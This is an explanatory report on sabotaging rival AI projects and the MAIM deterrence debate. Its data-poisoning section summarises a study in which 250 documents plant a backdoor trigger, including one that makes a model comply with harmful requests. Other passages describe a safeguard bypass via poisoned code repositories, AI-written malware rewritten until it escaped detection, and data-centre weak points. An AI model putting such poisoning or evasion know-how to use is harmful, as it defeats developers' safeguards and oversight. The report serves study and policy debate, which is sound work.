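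The learning process can also go wrong for reasons that engineers don't fully understand. When Google trained its PaLM model, described in a 2022 paper, the error jumped on about 20 occasions, at irregular intervals. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from shortly before the jump, skipped a few hundred batches of data and carried on. Engineers might respond the same way to a jump caused by an attack, which would hide the attack but also undo most of its effect.

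Training is more predictable overall than these incidents suggest. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final error on a set of computer code from much smaller runs, some using at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A developer that can make such forecasts will notice a model that falls well short of them. Banerjee and Aarne consider weakened models relatively easy to detect, because developers monitor performance and test what their models can do.

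But a developer that knows its model is disappointing may not know why. It might suspect a new design, a poor choice of data or an ordinary bug, much as Iran's engineers could blame Stuxnet's damage on bad parts. The saboteur would gain most if the team abandoned a good idea because it seemed not to work, since restarting the run would not correct that mistake. This would be hard to arrange. Developers usually test ideas in small runs first, so the saboteur might have to spoil those too, and in a consistent way.

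### What 250 poisoned documents can do

Developers train their models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model would be an implausible amount to write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

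The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set of text at random places, and trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

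The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model reads a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was a phrase that should make the model write gibberish. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token and the sum is over all N tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

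The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison by the extra clean text they train on.

The team found the same pattern when it poisoned a later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger could make the model comply with harmful requests, even when the team increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

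If 250 documents were also enough for a model like DeepSeek's V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about one token in 35 million would be poisoned. But V3 has about 50 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. It is also unclear whether the pattern applies to more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

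Even a successful backdoor of this kind would do little to stop an AI project. To avoid detection, the attacker designs the backdoor so that the model works normally until someone uses the trigger. The developer would therefore still have a model that could do research or design weapons. To make a model worse at everything, an attacker would have to counteract the clean text from which it keeps learning useful skills. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a small number of documents can do that.

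Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) infers from the same finding that poisoning a rival's data is a low-cost way to sabotage it. The finding supports that claim for planting a backdoor, but it doesn't show that an attacker could cheaply ruin a model. The article describes a model of national AI power by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, who left data poisoning for later work.

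A backdoor might also disappear before release. In a separate test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a product, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. The attacker also has to get the documents into the developer's data, which Anthropic considers harder than writing enough of them. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model.

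One person may already have poisoned a leading model on a small scale. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that this let users bypass the model's safeguards. R1 was still one of the strongest models of its time.

### How much time would sabotage buy?

Hendrycks and colleagues think disabling a rival's project is relatively easy because an attacker needs to find only one of many weak points. They say a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They estimate that moving the computers underground would make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at the machines. They therefore expect missiles would probably be unnecessary.

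In April 2025, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security, described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Many important parts come mostly or only from China and have long waiting lists, and the firm expects China to delay replacements if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. Gladstone redacted the details of the attack, so outsiders can't check the figures.

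Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that nobody knows whether such attacks would succeed. They argue that a developer could rebuild a damaged site, move its training elsewhere or spread the work over several places. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that much progress comes from better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on any one data centre. They expect sabotage to slow AI development for a while but not stop it. They point out that even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a severe effect.

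Suppose someone sabotages a training run that should take 90 days. The engineers go back to the last checkpoint they trust and repeat everything after it. This delays the run by d − c + r days, where d is the day they discover the problem, c is the day of that checkpoint, and r is the number of days they need to investigate and make repairs. The repair times below are guesses.

| What happens | Training to repeat | Investigation and repair | Delay |
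|---|---|---|---|
| Power fails on day 60, hours after a checkpoint | Less than a day | 7 days | About a week |
| Corruption starts on day 30 and engineers notice on day 40 | 10 days | 7 days | 17 days |
| Corruption starts on day 30 and engineers notice on day 90 | 60 days | 14 days | 74 days |
| The data is bad from the start and engineers notice on day 90 | 90 days | 14 days | 104 days |

The saboteur gains most by going unnoticed for a long time, but damage that is hard to notice probably also does less harm to the model. Developers can test a model throughout its training, so they would probably catch serious damage well before day 90. The saboteur could set the developer back further by also tampering with the checkpoints, or by making the engineers doubt which ones are clean, so that they restart from an earlier checkpoint than they otherwise would. Saving copies that nobody can alter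 afterwards would protect against this.

The longest delay in the table, 104 days, would not necessarily set the whole project back by that much. Other researchers could keep working during the delay, and the second run could use what they learned. A developer with spare chips could also start the new run before it finished investigating the old one. But an attack that broke scarce equipment could cause a longer delay than any in the table, if Gladstone is right about replacement times.

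The value of a delay to the attacker depends on how close the competitors are and how fast AI is improving. When Wildeford and Delaney wrote, they put China about six months behind the United States. A 74-day delay would close much of that gap, while a 17-day delay would hardly matter. But in the scenario that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, AI does the research and compresses a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, 74 days would be worth about two years of progress at today's pace. The two sides therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve as well as how well sabotage works.

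The attacker would also have to succeed more than once. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether states might run out of usable sabotage methods as each side strengthens its defences. They suggest that large training runs would be fairly easy to sabotage, but that a rival might get too little warning to stop a developer that needs only a little extra training on an existing model. They also worry that governments might move too slowly to have the methods ready in time.

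Sabotage on its own seems likely to delay a rival by weeks or a few months each time it succeeds. That could be valuable near a turning point, but it would not reliably keep the rival from ever building a system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that if better security made covert sabotage impossible, missile strikes would be the only option left to a state determined to stop a project.

### Does AI help the attacker or the defender more?

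AI models have become much better at hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports on the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend, but AISI does not yet know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

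The institute also has models attack simulated computer networks. One test, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network. Another, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and ends in an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical equipment. Cooling Tower is more relevant to sabotage because data centres also depend on such computers for cooling and power. In its earlier evaluation, AISI found that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. The model got stuck in the office computers, so the test did not show how well it could attack the industrial control system.

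A newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI cautions that the results don't show how models would perform against a company that defends its systems. A six-in-ten success rate is also less useful for secret sabotage than it sounds, because a failed attempt may alert the target.

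In 2026 American officials told the *New York Times* that hackers linked to China were probably behind recent breaches of government systems, including sensitive networks used by the FBI and the CIA. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* says the attackers used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released for cyberdefence. Beijing rejected the accusation, according to RMF24's *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA*. The reports describe no sabotage, but hackers who can break in to read files may also be able to alter them.

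AI can also help an intruder stay hidden. Anthropic said in September 2026 that a group resembling the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard had used AI to build a system that checked whether security software had flagged the group's malicious code and rewrote the code until it escaped detection (The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

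Defenders can use the same abilities to find their own weaknesses first. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used leading models to search its own research platform for settings an attacker could exploit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a well-funded project could have so many AI systems fixing bugs that even a determined state would struggle to get in. Artex typically tries known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed, so fixing flaws promptly would stop many of its attacks. But officials have warned that companies rushing to fix the flaws AI finds could cause outages.

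A leading developer can use its newest model for defence before anyone else has access to it, an advantage most targets lack. This head start may be short. AISI found that one open model trailed the best models in cyber ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A foreign agency might also misuse a commercial model, as the group that used Claude Code in 2025 did, or have a better model of its own.

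On this evidence, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders when an organisation is slow to fix known flaws. The leading developers may be able to keep pace with attackers in software, but finding bugs does little to protect them against a bribed engineer or a part that has been tampered with. RMF24 cites a *Financial Times* report that models from Anthropic and OpenAI might still be vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. Anthropic responded that the ratings behind the report came from RAND, which had no access to its systems.

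### Unconfirmed attacks and a known insider

The closest public claim of such sabotage comes from Gladstone, which says it learned of an attack on one component of an American AI data centre. If the attack had succeeded, it would have shut the whole site for months, according to TIME. Gladstone did not name the company, the component or the attacker, and the published account doesn't establish that a state was responsible or that a training run was the target.

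A better-documented case involves an insider with no known link to a state. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fired an intern who it said had maliciously interfered with the training of an AI model. According to the BBC, the company said that some accounts of the damage were exaggerated and that its commercial models were unaffected. The case shows that someone with ordinary access can disrupt training and that a large developer can withstand the disruption.

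Banerjee and Aarne think states have had little reason so far to spend heavily on making a rival's models worse, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race for AGI and AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. They expect this to change if AI becomes central to military power. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that sabotage hasn't happened, since successful covert sabotage would look like a disappointing model, and companies rarely explain publicly why a model disappoints.

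The United States has not settled how it would respond if it caught a saboteur. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the lack of a clear strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI is a significant gap. It proposes that the government commit in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions. These commitments would do less to deter an attacker who expected the damage to pass for an accident.

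## Would a government bomb a rival's data centres?

Governments at war have bombed data centres. In 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf, Russia attacked Ukrainian hosting companies, and Ukraine attacked Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. None of the targets was a frontier AI project, and no government appears to have bombed one. But the attacks are the best evidence so far of how easily data centres break and how long repairs take.

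### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* describes structural damage, fires, power cuts, and water damage from fire-suppression systems.

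The attack disrupted about 60 AWS services, including rented computers, file storage and databases. AWS divides each region into zones with separate buildings, power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The usual backup plans failed because Iran hit two of the three UAE zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The bank ADCB lost its app and contact centre. The ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat also had problems but soon recovered, according to EnterpriseAM, a news site that restored its own pages by moving to another AWS region.

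AWS first estimated that restoring power would take at least a day, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. After more attacks, it said that repairs in the UAE would take several months. In September it announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the UAE zones, and that it had "exhausted every option" for recovering customer data left in Bahrain, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. Some of the delay arose because Amazon had little reason to install new equipment while Iran might strike again.

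Accounts differ on whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site in March. AWS said a drone had struck close by. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency called the attack deliberate and said it was meant to identify what the centres did for the enemy's military and intelligence services. Iran might have aimed at the site and missed, or damaged it by accident and then claimed the attack was deliberate.

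The American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. But RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings hosted any military computing. It suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American companies and disrupt daily life. These were commercial cloud facilities, and no report suggests that Iran was trying to stop an AI project.

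Iran then threatened other companies. The Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. On 1 April Iran struck an AWS facility in Bahrain, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire (News On AIR, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*, 2026). The next day Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai in response to the killing of Iranians (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). Dubai denied that Iran had hit Oracle. That month Iran released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre that OpenAI and other American companies are helping to build in Abu Dhabi.

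In July, after a ceasefire broke down, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. It said it was retaliating for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on AWS's status page. Customers had already lost access to the Bahrain region in April, so there was no new outage to support the claim. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. Iran does not seem to have carried out any further strikes on data centres by December.

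Iran was probably not the first to deliberately target data centres from the air, although Kahn reports that it is believed to have been. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre early in its invasion. RUSI makes the narrower claim that nobody had used such force against the public cloud before Iran did.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

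Ukraine came closer than Iran to hitting an AI project. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, its drones damaged Yandex data centres in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which it used to develop AI models including YandexGPT. Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies since 23 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

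It isn't clear how much AI had to do with Ukraine's choice of target. *Ukraine's Drone Strikes on Yandex Data Centers Disrupt Russia's Digital Core* (Rivera, 2026) says Kyiv described the attacks as an effort to dismantle Russia's AI infrastructure. But UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*, citing Politico, says the aim was to disrupt military planning and communications. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* calls the strikes retaliation. The Sasovo site was once a machine-tool factory, so Tom's Hardware wondered whether Ukraine had meant to hit a factory. That became less likely after Ukraine hit two more Yandex sites and a data centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

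All three supercomputers probably suffered serious damage from fire and smoke, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Yandex cooled its machines with outside air, which may have carried soot into the electronics. Cleaning them could take months, and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years because sanctions prevent Yandex from simply ordering more. This assessment comes from computing specialists outside the company, and the researcher Oleg Shakirov told Politico that the real extent of the damage was unknown.

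Ukraine destroyed little computing power by frontier standards. When Yandex announced the three machines in 2021, they had fewer than 4,000 chips in total, and Nvidia has since replaced that type of chip with far faster ones. A Kremlin-aligned university had already put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. The strikes matter more as an example of what happens to a developer that loses its chips and can't buy new ones. A Chinese developer that lost its chips would have a milder version of the same problem because of American export controls.

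### How much of a frontier project is in one place?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, that is enough power for nearly 500,000 chips. Sites of this size are hard to hide. Epoch finds and measures them from satellite images and building permits, and a foreign intelligence agency could presumably do the same.

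Developers concentrate their chips because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. If a model has a trillion weights and each adjustment takes up two bytes, a site has to send about two terabytes after every step. Over a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second, that takes 160 seconds, while the step itself might take ten. Connections inside a data centre are fast enough to avoid this delay, but those between cities usually aren't.

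One solution is to exchange data less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had several groups of chips separately train their own copies of a model for hundreds of steps before combining their changes. In the simplest version, K sites start from common weights w, site k arrives at weights wₖ, and the new common weights are the average of all the copies, w′ = w + (1/K) Σ (wₖ − w). With eight groups, the method worked as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. In the example above, the sites would pause for 160 seconds after every 5,000 seconds of training, losing about 3 per cent of their time.

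Douillard and colleagues tested models with at most 400 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models today. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion weights on three continents. Large developers also spread ordinary training over several sites joined by very fast cables. Google did so for its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023, and in 2025 Microsoft linked AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Epoch concluded that year that a developer could feasibly spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites. Training by trial and error is easier to spread out, because the chips that generate a model's attempts at a problem exchange much less data.

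Spreading a training run across several sites greatly reduces what one strike can achieve. Suppose a run has 90 days left, the sites are equally large, and the surviving sites carry on without losing efficiency.

| Sites in the run | Computing power lost in one strike | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of it | Stops until the developer rebuilds or finds other chips |
| 2 | 50% | 180 days |
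| 4 | 25% | 120 days |
| 24 | 4% | 94 days |

An attacker would have to destroy 12 sites to double the length of a training run spread across 24. That would mean a bombing campaign across a whole country, which would be far more likely to start a war than a single raid.

Even a developer that trains at one site would not lose everything if that site were bombed, because it can keep copies of its weights, code and data elsewhere, and its researchers would probably be in another city. Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* that when Russia destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost, only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. A frontier developer needs far more spare capacity than a web host, but it could move chips from serving customers to training, though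 it would lose revenue. Its government might also force other companies to lend it chips.

### How long would rebuilding take?

xAI said it took 122 days in 2024 to turn an empty factory in Memphis into the first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 chips. The company had the chips, the money and a usable building, and it was not under attack. Amazon also had plenty of money, but it had still not restored parts of its Gulf network half a year after Iran's first strike.

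Waiting for equipment could take longer than construction. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, though a government could move a strategic project to the front of the queue. The chips are the most expensive part. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

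An attacker might be able to shut down a data centre without destroying its chips. Cooling units and generators usually stand outdoors, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the *Financial Times* that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. Repairing them would be quicker than replacing the chips, perhaps taking weeks if spare units were available. A fire inside the halls would do much more damage, because of the soot and water. A successful strike on one site could delay a project by weeks or by more than a year, depending mostly on whether the chips survive and whether the developer has others to use.

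### Can a developer bury or defend its data centres?

The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials began revising the design after Iran's attacks and now expect to spread most of the campus over several sites, put some buildings underground, and install interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. The Straits Times adds that officials may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

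Burial protects a data centre less well than it protects uranium. Iran's uranium can sit in a sealed tunnel without electricity, whereas a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power also has to get rid of a gigawatt of heat. Its power lines and cooling equipment come to the surface somewhere, and an attacker can hit them there. The chips would probably survive, so the developer could resume once it had repaired the power and cooling. Hendrycks and colleagues expect burial to make construction several times slower, which is a serious drawback for a developer in a race. Burial seems practical for a small military facility, but much less so for the largest training sites.

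Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Taken literally, this is too strong. In May 2023 Ukraine used an American Patriot system to shoot down a Kinzhal, which Russia calls a hypersonic missile, and the Pentagon confirmed it. But the Kinzhal flies much like an ordinary ballistic missile, and China's hypersonic gliders would probably be harder to hit. Ukraine's commander-in-chief also said in August 2024 that it had shot down only 28 of the 111 Kinzhals Russia had fired.

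Defenders do better against less advanced missiles, but even one that gets through can do serious damage. In June 2025 Iran fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning. President Trump said the defenders shot down 13, and satellite images showed that the other destroyed a communications dome. A data centre is a far larger target and, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, can't move when threatened. So the claim is roughly right about a determined attack by a major power, but the weapons don't have to be hypersonic. The drones that hit Amazon's data centres were slow and cost perhaps tens of thousands of dollars each.

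Distance protects American sites from such drones if an enemy launches them from abroad. China would need an intercontinental missile to hit Memphis from its own territory, and the United States could not tell whether the warhead was nuclear while the missile was in flight. An attacker could avoid that danger by launching drones from near the target. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bombers at air bases, including some bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine.

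To protect data centres from small drones, Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, suggests screens around generators and ventilation units, and nets to hinder aerial surveillance. Jamming is less reliable because some new drones emit no radio signals, and the law usually forbids companies to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, Stokel-Walker reports. These measures could stop a few saboteurs with small drones but would do little against a cruise missile.

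### Chip factories in Taiwan

A government that wanted to slow every frontier project at once could attack the factories that make the chips. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips at a few sites in Taiwan, within easy range of China's missiles. The factories are hard to replace. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there only in late 2024.

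The attack would not stop current training runs, since the chips in existing data centres would keep working. But it would set back the next generation of models, because developers have relied on huge yearly increases in computing power. It could even lengthen the lead of whichever country had the most chips at the time, currently the United States.

China might expect to lose less than the United States if TSMC's factories in Taiwan were destroyed, since American export controls already stop Chinese AI developers from buying TSMC's best chips. But Chinese industry buys many other chips from Taiwan, and China regards the island as its own territory. Bombing the factories would also start a war with Taiwan, which the United States might join. China would therefore be more likely to damage them in a war over Taiwan than in a separate attempt to slow AI.

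Some Americans have discussed destroying Taiwan's chip factories to keep them out of Chinese hands. In a 2021 article for the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan threaten to wreck TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that China would have less to gain. When the congressman Seth Moulton mentioned a similar idea in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister said its armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the factories. Bombs might not be necessary, since Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan.

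### Yudkowsky's case for air strikes

The best-known argument for bombing data centres is about preventing human extinction, not winning an AI race. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, believes that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, he argued in *Time* that a pause was not enough.

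He proposed that governments shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, lower the cap over time, and track every chip sold. Governments and armies would not be exempt. Countries would enforce this by international agreement, including against states that had not joined. If one of those states built a forbidden cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. He reasoned that a superintelligence would kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war would leave survivors.

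Many readers took this as a call for violence or for a nuclear first strike. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the lawful use of force by states, and that a clear and credible threat should make strikes unnecessary. He and Nate Soares restated the proposal in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also write that if diplomacy failed to stop a state that defied the ban, other states should destroy its data centre, even if that state had nuclear weapons and might use them.

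The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, complained in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when danger is near, yet ask for measures that could kill huge numbers of people. Yudkowsky would answer that the first clear test of the prediction might be extinction itself. But a government deciding whether to risk nuclear war would reasonably want stronger evidence than an argument that many experts reject.

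The philosopher William MacAskill takes the danger from AI seriously but criticised the plan in his review of the book. He thought a ban was very unlikely to happen and could do harm if governments handled it badly. Stopping the leading developers would let others catch up, so if the ban later collapsed, more competitors would be racing than before.

Enforcement would also depend on good intelligence. Satellites can show how big a data centre is and roughly how much heat it gives off, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. A government could bomb the wrong building, or miss a training run split among small sites. Under a limit of eight chips, inspectors would have to look for clusters that fit in a single cabinet. Tracking chips from the factory would help, but smugglers have already moved many thousands past American export controls.

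Yudkowsky's plan therefore relies on the United States and China agreeing to it first. If they did, and a small country broke the rules, they could probably deal with it by cutting off its chip supply, and might never need to bomb it. Without their agreement, the largest forbidden data centres would be in the United States and China, and anyone who bombed them would be attacking a nuclear power.

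## Does the threat of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could deter the United States and China from making a serious bid for superintelligence, without either having to attack, because each can expect the other to wreck such a bid. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

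### The argument step by step

A government has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether it expects the rival to control the system and dominate everyone else, or to lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, that promises of good behaviour would not change this. For example, an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

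*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the danger will come from "intelligence recursion", its term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. Such research could make a short lead impossible to close. People would also be most likely to lose control at this stage, because they would supervise very little of the work.

Sabotage, meanwhile, looks like a small effort compared with what it would prevent. A frontier project depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja also consider security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax. Fixing these weaknesses would be slow and expensive, and a developer that tried would fall behind its competitors. A government planning a bid for dominance must therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it finishes, and Hendrycks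 and colleagues conclude that the government will hold back.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a race depends on how the target responds. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025) restates the argument for deterrence with the United States in the lead. For deterrence to work, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence and therefore be willing to sabotage American projects, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. If the United States would carry on regardless, China could not deter it, even if China feared that outcome and was able to sabotage the projects.

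### A claim about the world and a piece of advice

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the world is already close to this situation, since states can spy on large AI projects and damage them, and have good reason to. They also advise governments on how to keep it stable. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper doesn't clearly separate the claim from the advice, and a reader who defended MAIM in a comment on their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer.

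The advice is for governments to tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would prepare cyberattacks, watch each other's progress, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Eventually they would allow inspections. They would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Delaney points out that a government that wanted MAIM to work might therefore choose not to aim for RAND's highest level of security, which is meant to stop the most capable spy agencies.

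That would leave model weights open to theft as well as sabotage. The reader who defended MAIM counted theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the countries. Counting it that way makes sense for a government that fears domination, but not for one that fears an uncontrolled system.

Someone can accept MAIM's claim about deterrence without accepting its policy advice. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects its projects, hides its progress and threatens massive retaliation against any saboteur. They think this is risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements, and it would leave open the possibility of an outright American victory.

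### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works because a state can strike back after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. Suppose a first strike costs I and has a probability π of destroying all the enemy's weapons, which would bring the attacker a gain of V. If it fails, the enemy strikes back and does damage D. The attacker's expected net gain is πV − (1 − π)D − I, which is positive only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

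With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile if the gain is above about 12, but at a 10 per cent chance the gain must be above 910. As π, the chance of success, approaches zero, the required gain grows without limit. This is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines, where a strike is unlikely to destroy them.

The paper assumes that whoever first builds and controls an AGI will dominate everyone else completely. The loser would then have no second strike, so it would have to carry out any threat before the winner finished. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive, the loser could still retaliate, but it would also have less reason to fear losing the race.

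| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to giving a rival dominance |
| When the response must come | After the attack has begun | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Disables the project, at least for a while |
| Who uses force first | The state that ignores the threat | The state that carries out the threat |

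Critics have pointed to many such differences. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation very likely, including visible attacks, a known attacker and weapons that survive a first strike, and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard for MAIM. They argue that a government might hold back because it expects someone to ruin its training run, even if it would never find out who did it, and that the saboteur does not need weapons that can survive an attack, because it acts first.

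This answer addresses attribution and survival, but it makes timing and credibility harder problems. Under MAD, a government can wait until an attack is under way, whereas MAIM requires it to decide that an unfinished project has become intolerable and then start the violence itself.

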